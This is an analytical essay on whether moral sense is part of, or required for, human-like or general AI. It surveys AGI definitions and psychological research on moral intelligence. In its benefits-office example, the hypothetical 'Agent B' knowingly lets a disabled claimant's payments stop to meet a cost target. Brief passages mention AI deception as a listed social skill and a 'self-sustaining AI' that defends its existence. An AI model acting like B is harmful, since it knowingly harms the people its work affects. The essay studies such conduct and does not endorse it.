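# Is Ethical Intelligence a Necessary Part of Human-Like or Powerful AI?

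## What does the question ask?

Ethical intelligence, or moral sense, is the set of abilities and dispositions that lets an agent notice what matters morally, judge it well and act accordingly. People have doubted that machines could have it for about as long as they have discussed thinking machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Turing (1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He then discussed the objections he expected. One kind of objection is that machines may do a good deal, but there is some further thing that no machine will ever do. The examples he collected include having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and being able to "tell right from wrong".

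Turing replied that people who make these claims usually offer no support for them. He suspected that they had seen machines that were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and capable of little variety, and had concluded that all machines must be the same. He also thought that many of the objections were really about consciousness. If critics were shown a method by which a machine could do one of the things on the list, they would find the method too mechanical to count. He then answered several of the items individually, including the strawberries and the inability to make mistakes, but did not return to telling right from wrong.

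Someone who argues that machines cannot think because they cannot tell right from wrong assumes that machines will never have this ability and that thinking requires it. Turing's reply addresses only the first assumption. A person could accept the reply in full and still wonder whether a mind needs a sense of right and wrong.

### Competence and motivation

Turing lists "be kind" separately from telling right from wrong, and the two do seem different. One part of ethical intelligence is moral competence, the ability to recognise what is morally relevant, weigh it, and reach and explain a sound judgement. The other is moral motivation, which means caring about moral considerations and being moved to act by them.

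In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, and divide it into five skills. A competent agent picks out the morally relevant features of a situation, decides how much each one matters, can give the reasons they matter, combines those reasons into an overall verdict, and recognises when it needs more information. They call the first skill, separating relevant features from a mass of irrelevant detail, moral sensitivity. They point out that most tests of AI systems don't measure this skill because the person who wrote the scenario has already picked out the relevant features.

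Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that "moral competence" also has a stronger sense, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. They hold that current language models lack competence in that sense. The narrower sense is more convenient for this question because it lets us ask about ability and caring separately.

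Psychologists have made a similar distinction in people. James Rest's model of moral behaviour has four components: sensitivity, judgement, motivation, and implementation (carrying out the decision). Narvaez (2017), who worked with Rest, describes people skilled in sensitivity as quick and accurate at reading a moral situation and seeing what part they might play in it. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) scored the components separately, each with a different measure, using records from 385 dental students.

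### One case, four agents

Suppose a government office uses an AI system to run its disability payments, and the managers have told the system to cut costs. A clerk mistyped one digit of a claimant's reference number, so her file shows that she missed a medical review she actually attended. Under the office's procedure, the system will stop her payments on Friday. She cannot work and has no other income.

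Agent A treats the file as a saving. The evidence of the mistake is in the database, and A could find it if someone asked for a reconciliation of the records, but A sees nothing in the file that gives it a reason to look. Because A lacks moral sensitivity, it never uses whatever powers of moral judgement it may have. We can't tell from this case whether A would care if it noticed the mistake. It may be like a well-meaning official who fails to see what is on the desk.

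Agent B could write a faultless memo explaining that the error is not the claimant's, that the harm to her is severe, and that the office has no right to this saving. It then lets the payments stop, because its goal is to cut costs and nothing in the memo motivates it to do otherwise. Philosophers call such an agent an amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes an amoralist as someone apparently rational who seems to make moral judgements but remains entirely indifferent to them. The word "seems" matters because philosophers dispute whether anyone can make a moral judgement and be indifferent to it. According to motivational internalism, as Bromwich (2013) sets it out, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists deny this and cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday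 counterexamples. An internalist can redescribe B as an agent that knows what other people call wrong but makes no moral judgement of its own. On a mild version of internalism, B could also have a slight motivation to keep the payments going, which its goal of cutting costs outweighs.

Agent C restores the payments because its software includes a rule to hold any suspension where two records share a name and a date of birth and differ by one digit in the reference number. C does not understand what the rule is for. If the clerk had mistyped the review date instead, C would have stopped the payments. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a plan for testing AI models' moral competence, distinguishes competence from performance in an interview with the UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is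 producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. His remark that "you can perform well but not understand" describes C.

Agent D notices the mismatch, understands that a disabled woman is about to lose her income because of someone else's mistake, and restores the payments for that reason.

| Agent | Notices the wrong | Can judge and explain it | Moved by it | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
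| A | No | Never gets the chance | Unknown | Stop |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Stop |
| C | No | No | No | Continue |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continue |

An auditor who saw only the payments could not tell A from B, or C from D. More cases would help. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) proposes a way to test agents from their behaviour alone. If a situation is reworded without changing anything morally relevant, the agent's decision should stay the same. If the moral stakes rise step by step, the decision may change at some point but should not switch back and forth. In one scenario, a company has instructed a support agent to mark customers whose current plan does not suit them, and the agent meets a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade for lack of money. The price of the upgrade then rises from a trivial fee to half the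 customer's monthly pension. The paper presents the test as a minimum requirement, which seems right, since a version of C with enough rules might pass it, and so might B, whose indifference is consistent.

D has full ethical intelligence, but one may still ask whether it is a moral agent, meaning one whose conduct others can morally assess and whom they may hold responsible. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson think that a machine could make ethical decisions and act on them while lacking the qualities that make humans responsible for what they do. They welcome this, because they want the blame for a machine's misconduct to fall on its designers and builders. Others define agency by the quality of judgement. The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four types, which *Ethics of Artificial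 Intelligence* (2025) illustrates: ethical impact agents (a robot jockey), implicit ethical agents (a safe autopilot), explicit ethical agents (a program that estimates utility by formal methods), and full ethical agents, which make explicit ethical judgements and can generally give a reasonable justification for them. C is an implicit ethical agent at best. On that wording, though, B qualifies as a full ethical agent alongside D, because B is good at making and justifying ethical judgements.

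Moral status is different again. A being has it if others owe it moral consideration. The claimant has it, and would have it even if she were a newborn baby with no moral competence. Whether D has it depends on what grounds moral status. The common answer is sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain, though *Artificial Persons* (2026) defends the view that an artificial person need be neither sentient nor conscious. Whether moral agency requires consciousness is a separate dispute. We could know everything others owe D without knowing whether D needs its moral sense to be intelligent.

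### Capability and propensity

People who evaluate AI systems have their own version of the contrast between A and B. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased by gender or age when it does so. The system finds the best allocation when those factors are absent, so more thorough tests of its ability would not explain its failures.

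Ability and propensity also affect success differently. In the standard model of test performance, a test-taker with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve and a sets its steepness. This probability always rises with ability. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the result so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They illustrate this with risk aversion. Offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, an agent does best on average with the $30 gamble, which is worth $15. A reckless agent chooses the $500 gamble, and an over-cautious one takes the $10.

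Moral competence fits fairly easily on the capability side of this scheme. Moral motivation looks more like a propensity, and the 28 propensities in Romero and colleagues' battery include altruism and benevolence. The two-sided curve also makes moral sense in the benefits office, where an overly benevolent system might restore every payment, including those for fraudulent claims. But a propensity is only a regular pattern in behaviour, which can have many causes. C, for example, has a propensity to protect claimants from mistyped digits but has no moral motivation. A measured tendency to act well is therefore evidence that a system cares, but fairly weak evidence if nobody has checked how the system behaves when the rule does not fit.

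Regulators may care most about the tendency. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI requires model providers to consider propensities as well as capabilities when they identify systemic risks.

### Three senses of "necessary"

In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas writes that as AI reaches human-level intelligence it "will need moral knowledge and decision-making capacities". "Need" here could mean at least three things.

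The question may be about meaning. A triangle needs three sides because a figure without them is not a triangle. On this reading, "human-level intelligence" includes moral knowledge by definition, so anyone who applies the phrase to a system without moral knowledge is misusing it. The evidence is how people use the phrase and what they would call an agent like B. The obvious risk is that someone could win the argument just by choosing a definition. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* notes that scholars still debate the criteria for moral intelligence, and whether being human is one of them. If it is, no machine can have moral intelligence, but we have learned nothing about machines. Turing would not settle whether machines can think by asking how people ordinarily use the word "think", and some of his caution applies here.

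The need may instead be causal, as a fire needs oxygen. On this reading, a system cannot acquire some ability, or cannot exercise it, without moral sense. This claim depends on facts about how minds and machines work, and a single working counterexample can refute it. If B outperformed every human administrator at running a benefits office, then running a benefits office would not causally require moral motivation. That result would not affect the claim that B falls short of human intelligence by definition.

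Or it may be a requirement that people should adopt because of its effects. A car without brakes is still a car and can reach high speed, but there are excellent reasons to keep it off the road. Someone who wants to require developers to build in moral sense, or test for it, can say the same about AI. For this purpose, B is the reason for the requirement rather than a counterexample to it. Rosas seems to have something like this in mind when he adds that artificial agents, unlike humans, should not be free to step outside moral thinking for self-interested reasons.

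People easily switch between these readings within an argument. For example, "Real intelligence includes wisdom, so we need not fear a very intelligent machine" starts with a claim about what a word means and ends with a prediction about what a machine will do. If "intelligence" does include wisdom, then a dangerous machine should not be called intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous.

### Human-like, general, powerful

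The words "human-like" and "powerful" matter as much as "necessary" does, and Turing's discussion of mistakes shows that the two qualities can conflict. Critics supposed that an interrogator could unmask a machine by giving it sums, since it would never get one wrong. Turing answered that a machine built for the imitation game would make errors on purpose. Perfect arithmetic makes a machine more useful but less like a person, so a designer who wants it to seem human has to hide some of its ability.

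"Human-like" can mean resembling humans in what they can do or in the kind of mind they do it with. Freire and colleagues caution that human-like performance need not come from a human-like mind. C resembles a decent official in its output on one Friday, and D does so in its reasons as well. B is harder to classify because some people are indifferent to right and wrong, and we still consider them human. "Human-like" might also mean like every human, like a typical one, or like humans at their best, and moral sense could be necessary for one of these but not for another.

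The "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to breadth. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on the range and the level. If working out what one ought to do is among those tasks, then a system that cannot do it has a gap, much as it would if it could not plan. This argument supports requiring only moral competence, because B can do the task as well as anyone despite its indifference.

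"Powerful" means able to achieve a wide range of goals in the world, whatever the goals are. B looks at least as effective as D at meeting the managers' target on the day, since it saves one more claimant's payments. It may also have an advantage over A, because an agent that can recognize a wrong can predict who will be angry about it. Whether B stays ahead through a year of appeals, court judgments and staff who no longer trust it depends on how other people respond to such an agent, which the definition of power does not cover.

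## Which capabilities do the standard accounts of AI list, and where is morality among them?

Agent B from the benefits office, which can explain a wrong well but does not care about it, would lose few marks, if any, under the main definitions of AGI. Agent A, which never notices the wrong, would do nearly as well. These definitions were written for other purposes, such as tracking progress, planning for a future technology or deciding whether AGI has already arrived. Moral ability does appear in a few places, and one definition requires an AGI to pass a very easy moral test.

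*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel, which described AGI as having some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", and as able to solve many kinds of complex problem, including ones that were new to it. Self-control here seems to mean only that the system runs itself, not the virtue that the word describes in a person.

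### Ten domains from human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition to date. Its 33 authors include computer scientists, an economist and a psychologist who specialises in intelligence testing. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from statistical analysis of test scores. They adapt it into ten domains, give each one 10% of the marks, and treat a total of 100% as AGI.

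| Domain (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adaptation | 0% | 7% |
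| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall, and not making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, musical judgement | 0% | 6% |
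| Speed | Quick reading, writing, comparing and reacting | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The two models are OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the totals can mislead, because a system could reach 90% while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and so have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the full profile of scores.

None of the ten domains is moral or even social. According to the paper, interpersonal skills are spread across the list. To caption images well, for example, a system needs to recognise emotions in faces. Theory of mind, working out what other people believe, want or feel, has a 2% weight within on-the-spot reasoning. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the system has to judge whether she is likely to know. Cognitive empathy,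 understanding other people's feelings without necessarily sharing them, comes under common sense.

Morality comes under common sense too. An appendix sets two tests for the 2% assigned to common sense, and a system must pass both to earn any of it. It must score above 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical know-how, and above 80% on the Commonsense Morality part of ETHICS, an earlier dataset by Hendrycks and others. In that part, a system reads short accounts of what someone did and marks whether the act was clearly wrong.

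A system that got only 75% of the moral questions right but earned full marks everywhere else would score 98%. Since only 100% signifies AGI, its moral mistakes would keep it from qualifying. One prominent definition of AGI therefore already makes a moral test necessary, in the sense of "necessary" that concerns the meaning of a term.

The requirement is weak, however. A system can misjudge almost a fifth of the cases and still pass, and GPT-4 received the full 2% for common sense while scoring nothing for on-the-spot reasoning. The paper's sample question for this item is whether people would typically get mad if they found out someone had burned children for fun. To answer it, a system needs to predict other people's anger, which B could do without objecting to burning children. A could probably answer it too, because the question's writer has already picked out the feature that matters.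 Moral and physical common sense together count for the same 2% as rhythm and musical judgement.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive. They leave out kinaesthetic abilities (skill in moving the body), which the psychologist Howard Gardner counts as a form of intelligence, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. They add that their examples are specific to English and that other weightings would be reasonable. They do not discuss why they have no separate domain for moral ability. The most likely explanation is that they started from CHC theory, which has no broad moral ability, rather than that they considered such a domain and rejected it.

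### Ten faculties, and a separate place for values

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements and other outputs), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

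The paper proposes scoring AI systems on each of the ten faculties separately, without combining the results into one score. An evaluator would give a system a range of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and calculate the share of people the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten faculties would do at least as well as half the sample on each one. The paper presents such scores only for hypothetical systems.

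The full taxonomy is detailed enough to have entries for judging the loudness of a sound, remembering to get milk at the store, and forgetting outdated information. The specialist knowledge it lists includes law, finance and medicine. It has no entry for moral judgement or moral knowledge.

Social cognition is the listed capability closest to morality. It consists of social perception (reading faces, tone of voice and body language), theory of mind, and social skills. Social skills are the ability to recognise, understand and act according to social norms or expectations, and they include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues note that people could consider deception and persuasion harmful, depending on the context, but still include them among the abilities a generally intelligent system should have. By their account, an inability to mislead people is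 therefore a gap in general intelligence, while an inability to tell when misleading them is wrong is a gap only so far as social norms cover the case.

Norms often cover morality. Most societies disapprove of lying and cruelty, so a system that knew the norms well would get many moral questions right. But a norm can also be trivial or bad. In the benefits office, staff expect one another to follow the procedure that stops the claimant's payments, and an agent skilled only at meeting expectations would have no reason to object.

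Burnell and colleagues briefly discuss propensities outside their taxonomy. These include how far the system is "aligned" with human values, how willing it is to take risks, how it usually solves problems and how it deals with people. They consider these important for safety and a critical area of study, but a full account is beyond the scope of their paper on cognitive capabilities.

An evaluator can report B's indifference separately, which is a clear reason to leave moral motivation off a list of abilities. That reason does not apply to moral competence, which is an ability.

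Burnell and colleagues do explain two other omissions. They leave out processing speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and creativity because it is hard to separate from intelligent behaviour in general and judgements of quality are subjective. Someone could similarly argue that moral judgement is too contested to measure, but the paper does not make that argument.

The 2026 taxonomy follows an earlier DeepMind framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023), which graded systems on how well they perform and how general they are, and tied the grades to human percentiles. A "competent" system, for example, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one matches the 90th percentile. *Levels of AGI* mainly contributed the grading and did not specify exactly which abilities an evaluator should test. The 2026 list of faculties partly fills that gap.

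### What general intelligence can do without

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current large language models are already AGI. They look for breadth and depth. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and depth means strong performance within them. Chen's group sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation of the kind Turing's test requires. The second is expert work, including gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve and the group does not require.

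They make much of their case by removing requirements. General intelligence need not be perfect, because human experts make mistakes, and it need not extend to every task, because no individual can do everything. It need not work like a human brain or exceed human ability. They also argue that it does not need a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Johnson adds that they see speed, efficiency and profitability as possible products of general intelligence rather than parts of it.

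They also reject autonomy as a requirement, so a system that never sets its own goals can still be intelligent. Will Conner, a reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes a passage in which they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. He also reports them as saying that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. If his account is right, they separate moral agency from intelligence but leave open where moral competence belongs.

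Of the domains the *Nature* comment lists, practical reasoning is the closest to morality. Philosophers use the term for all reasoning about what to do, including what one morally ought to do. In discussions of AI, it can also mean everyday problem solving, such as fixing a tap. The list includes moral judgement only if "practical reasoning" is meant in the philosophers' sense.

Daniel Story points out that the comment by Chen and his colleagues starts from a common informal definition of AGI, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics bring up tasks that involve the body, Chen and his colleagues reply that it is anthropocentric to require them. Story finds this puzzling, since their own definition is anthropocentric.

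One could treat moral judgement in either of these ways. Deciding whether a claimant deserves her payments looks like a cognitive task that humans do, so the opening definition would seem to include it. But Chen and his colleagues also want to separate what intelligence requires from what humans merely happen to have because of how they evolved. Someone who thinks morality is a product of our history as a social species could therefore exclude it. The comment doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on whether moral sense is something intelligence requires or something humans merely happen to have.

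In the same Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from outputs. He argues that a big enough look-up table could, in principle, give the right reply to any typed message, but nobody would call the table intelligent. His objection also applies to moral tests. Burnell and colleagues deliberately focus on what a system can accomplish rather than how, so agent C, with enough rules, could get the same score as agent D.

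### Definitions by work and by power

Some accounts describe what AI could do in the world but include little about the abilities behind it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. The charter also makes a moral commitment, that OpenAI will make AGI benefit all of humanity, but this concerns the company's conduct and is not part of the definition, so a system could count as AGI even if OpenAI broke the commitment.

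Whether the definition requires moral competence depends on what employers pay for. Judges, nurses and benefits officers need to make moral judgements at work, and a machine that outperformed them would presumably need to as well. But the definition covers only "most" work, so a machine could fail at all such jobs and still qualify. It could also qualify by doing them in a way that employers valued but the people affected did not.

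OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used an economic definition of AGI: an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this standard because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. The standard also requires no moral ability, except where a lack of it would cost money.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and carry out tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would. It has no body but can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owners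 can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed.

Nothing in Amodei's description concerns the system's morals. The comparison with a good employee comes closest, because we expect a good employee to refuse some instructions, but the trait he picks out is asking for clarification. The omission makes sense because he wants to work out what such a system could do for medicine, poverty and other problems, and for that he needs to know how capable it is.

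Hendrycks and colleagues also treat power as a separate matter. Alongside AGI, they define several types of AI that could arrive before or after it. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. "Self-sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. They define each type by what it can do, without mentioning a sense of right and wrong. A system could fit any of these definitions without passing the small moral test that AGI has to pass.

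### A formula for intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition that avoids lists altogether. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, human or not, and they started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote this as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ in a very large set.

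The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, the rule that turns everything it has seen so far into its next action. Each μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The set contains every environment that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

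K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Υ(π), the weighted total, measures the agent's intelligence. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, so the formula is more a definition than a practical test.

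If there were only two environments, whose shortest programs were 1 and 2 bits long, their weights would be 1/2 and 1/4. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second would score 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65.

Now suppose the agent earns its 0.8 by a method that injures a bystander. If injuries don't affect the environment's reward, the score is still 0.65. If the injury lowers the reward by 0.5, the agent's expected reward in the second environment is only 0.3, and its score falls to 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.525.

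By comparison, a careful agent that never injures anyone earns 0.6 in the second environment, because care takes time. It scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 with or without the penalty for injuries. The measure ranks it as less intelligent than the other agent when there is no penalty and more intelligent when the penalty is 0.5, although neither agent's behaviour changes. Morality therefore affects the measure only where the environment's reward includes it.

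Strictly, adding a penalty to the toy case creates a new environment, with a slightly different program and perhaps a different weight. Legg and Hutter's sum includes versions with the penalty, without it, and with a bonus for injuring the bystander. An agent does well overall if it can quickly find out which version it is in and act accordingly. That may well require it to notice the bystander, which is part of moral sensitivity, but it does not require it to prefer that the bystander stay unhurt. In the version with the bonus, that preference would lower the agent's score.

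### Accounts that mention ethics

Some researchers do discuss ethics as something AGI still needs. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on AGI across computer science, neuroscience and psychology. Its chapter on missing pieces and future work has a heading for ethics and moral judgement within the part on emotional and social understanding. This comes closer than the other accounts to naming moral judgement as an ability that present systems lack.

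It is less clear that they count morality as part of intelligence. The same chapter covers energy use and environmental impact, which are consequences of building AI rather than abilities. They define intelligence as the capacity to acquire, apply and adapt knowledge across tasks and environments, and AGI as broad, human-level reasoning and learning without retraining for each task. Neither definition includes morality. In their summary they call for systems that are "not only intelligent but also transparent, value-aligned, and socially grounded", and that wording would allow a system to be intelligent first and acquire its values separately.

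Elsewhere, though, Qureshi and colleagues write that AGI aims to replicate the full spectrum of human cognition, giving reasoning, learning, memory, perception and adaptation as examples. If moral judgement is part of human cognition, the full spectrum includes it even though the examples do not. The same largely applies to any account that defines AGI by everything, or almost everything, a human mind can do.

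The accounts compare as follows.

| Account | Purpose | Items nearest to morality | Stated reason for omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score AI systems against a well-educated adult | A test of commonsense morality, within the 2% for common sense; theory of mind | None for the lack of a moral domain |
| Burnell and colleagues | Profile AI systems against a sample of adults | Social norms, cooperation, theory of mind | Alignment with human values is a propensity, outside a list of capabilities; none for moral judgement |
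| Chen and colleagues in *Nature* | Argue that AGI has arrived | Practical reasoning | None reported for moral judgement |
| OpenAI's charter | State the company's mission | Paid work that calls for moral judgement | None |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Work out what advanced AI could achieve | Working as a smart employee would | None |
| Legg and Hutter | Define intelligence for any agent | Whatever moral consequences the reward contains | None; the measure allows any goal |
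| Qureshi and colleagues | Survey the routes to AGI | Ethics and moral judgement, among the missing pieces | Does not apply, though their definition of intelligence has no moral part |

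## Do psychologists recognise a moral intelligence in humans?

CHC theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their ten domains, doesn't include a broad moral ability. This is weak evidence against a moral intelligence, because psychologists mostly haven't run the tests that could find one. Some psychologists do argue for a moral intelligence or something close to it, but many of the instruments rely on self-ratings, and the best-known test of moral judgement overlaps with verbal ability.

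### How an ability gets onto the list

To identify mental abilities, psychologists give the same people many tests whose questions have better and worse answers. They then calculate the correlation, r, between each pair of tests, which ranges from −1 to 1. When r is near 0, scores on one test barely help predict scores on the other. Mental tests nearly always correlate positively. Charles Spearman explained this early in the twentieth century by a general factor, g. But some tests correlate more strongly than g can explain. Suppose a vocabulary test and a reading test correlate at 0.7, and so do two tests of rotating shapes, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial one at only 0.4. Factor analysis, the statistical method used to find such clusters, would identify a verbal ability and a spatial ability that partly share a common source.

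CHC theory comes from many studies of this kind. *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences* (Schneider, Mayer and Newman, 2016) describes how John Carroll reanalysed the world's factor-analytic evidence up to about 1990 and identified around 10 broad abilities and 70 narrow ones. Later researchers combined his scheme with a similar theory by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, and the combined theory now has 16 broad abilities. Bryan (2020) calls it the most widely used model of its type.

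Factor analysis can only find abilities that someone has tested. Carroll's data came from cognitive tests of abilities such as vocabulary, reasoning, memory and perception. Psychologists who studied moral judgement mostly worked separately, on child development, and used interviews and dilemmas. Their tests were not in Carroll's data, so a moral factor could not have appeared.

Schneider and colleagues set out six conditions for adding a broad ability:

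- It covers a clearly described range of problems.
- Psychologists can measure it with performance tests.
- It grows with age and correlates positively with known abilities.
- Tests of it correlate more with one another than with tests of other things.
- It predicts something important even after researchers account for established abilities. The bar here is low, since many broad abilities add only 2% to 6% of explained variation to what general intelligence predicts.
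- It has links to brain systems that evolved to help humans survive and reproduce, which rules out skill with computers, for instance.

They also hold that intelligence excludes anything defined by preferences or motivation. On this view, researchers may find that clever people are kinder, or that they are not, but kindness cannot be part of the definition of "clever". This rules out moral motivation before any testing, so agent B's indifference would not count against its intelligence, and only moral competence could count as part of intelligence.

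### Gardner's objection

Howard Gardner rejects the idea that test scores should decide what counts as an intelligence. His theory of multiple intelligences, presented in *Frames of Mind* in 1983, includes musical and bodily intelligence, and two personal intelligences for understanding oneself and others. He uses eight criteria to judge whether an ability counts as an intelligence. He asks whether brain damage can destroy or spare the ability separately, and whether prodigies or savants have it to an unusual degree. He also asks whether it has an identifiable core operation, a typical course of development up to expert level, and a plausible evolutionary history. The last three criteria are support from experiments, support from test scores, and whether people can express the ability in a symbol system such as words or musical notation.

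There is some evidence that moral sense meets the first of these. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (Fair and Fasko, 2025), a critical review of the research, cites a study of patients whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. These patients had normal language and intelligence but never learned moral rules or social conventions, and went on to shoplift and ignore punishment. However, the review also reports that Joshua May and his colleagues concluded that moral judgement relies on a network spread across the brain. The parts of this network do general jobs, such as working out consequences and other people's intentions. The injury may therefore have removed something that moral learning needs rather than a separate moral faculty.

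In *Intelligence Reframed* (1999), Gardner devotes a chapter to whether there is a moral intelligence and concludes that there is not. He sees an intelligence as a capacity to process a certain kind of information, whereas morality concerns values and conduct. He notes that Goethe and Goebbels both had great command of German but put it to very different uses, a difference that reflects their character rather than their linguistic intelligence. Gardner wants a broader concept of intelligence, but not one that includes every human virtue.

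This is a strong argument against treating goodness as a form of intelligence. It is weaker against moral competence, because identifying the wrong in a case file and explaining it looks very much like processing information. Gardner could reply that B is only applying its logical and personal intelligences to a moral subject, as a lawyer applies them to a contract. That may be true, but it is a claim about how abilities correlate, so test scores could help settle it.

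Blomberg (2005) has a different objection, that a theory Gardner describes as a new definition of human nature cannot leave out the moral and spiritual. This seems fair as a criticism of the theory's ambition, but it does not show that the missing part is an intelligence.

### Self-ratings, expertise and wisdom

The phrase "moral intelligence" is popular in writing about business leadership, largely because of a 2005 book by Doug Lennick and Fred Kiel. They divide moral intelligence into integrity, responsibility, forgiveness and compassion. In their questionnaire, the Moral Competency Inventory, people rate how well 40 statements about their own conduct fit them. Although writers in this field often call moral intelligence an ability, the questionnaire contains no moral problems to solve.

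Self-rated tests of emotional intelligence have the same weakness. As Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* points out, people can too easily agree that they are sensitive to others' feelings, and the scores overlap heavily with ordinary measures of personality. Self-ratings of morality may be even worse, since dishonest people have a reason to claim to be honest. The economists Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol had 427 Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and report the number, with an extra half-hour of leave for each point. Nobody could check individual reports, but honest ones should average 3.5. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance test were more honest on average. When Ruffle and Tobol repeated the experiment with 156 civilians for cash, cognitive tests again predicted honesty, but people's answers to general questions about their own honesty did not.

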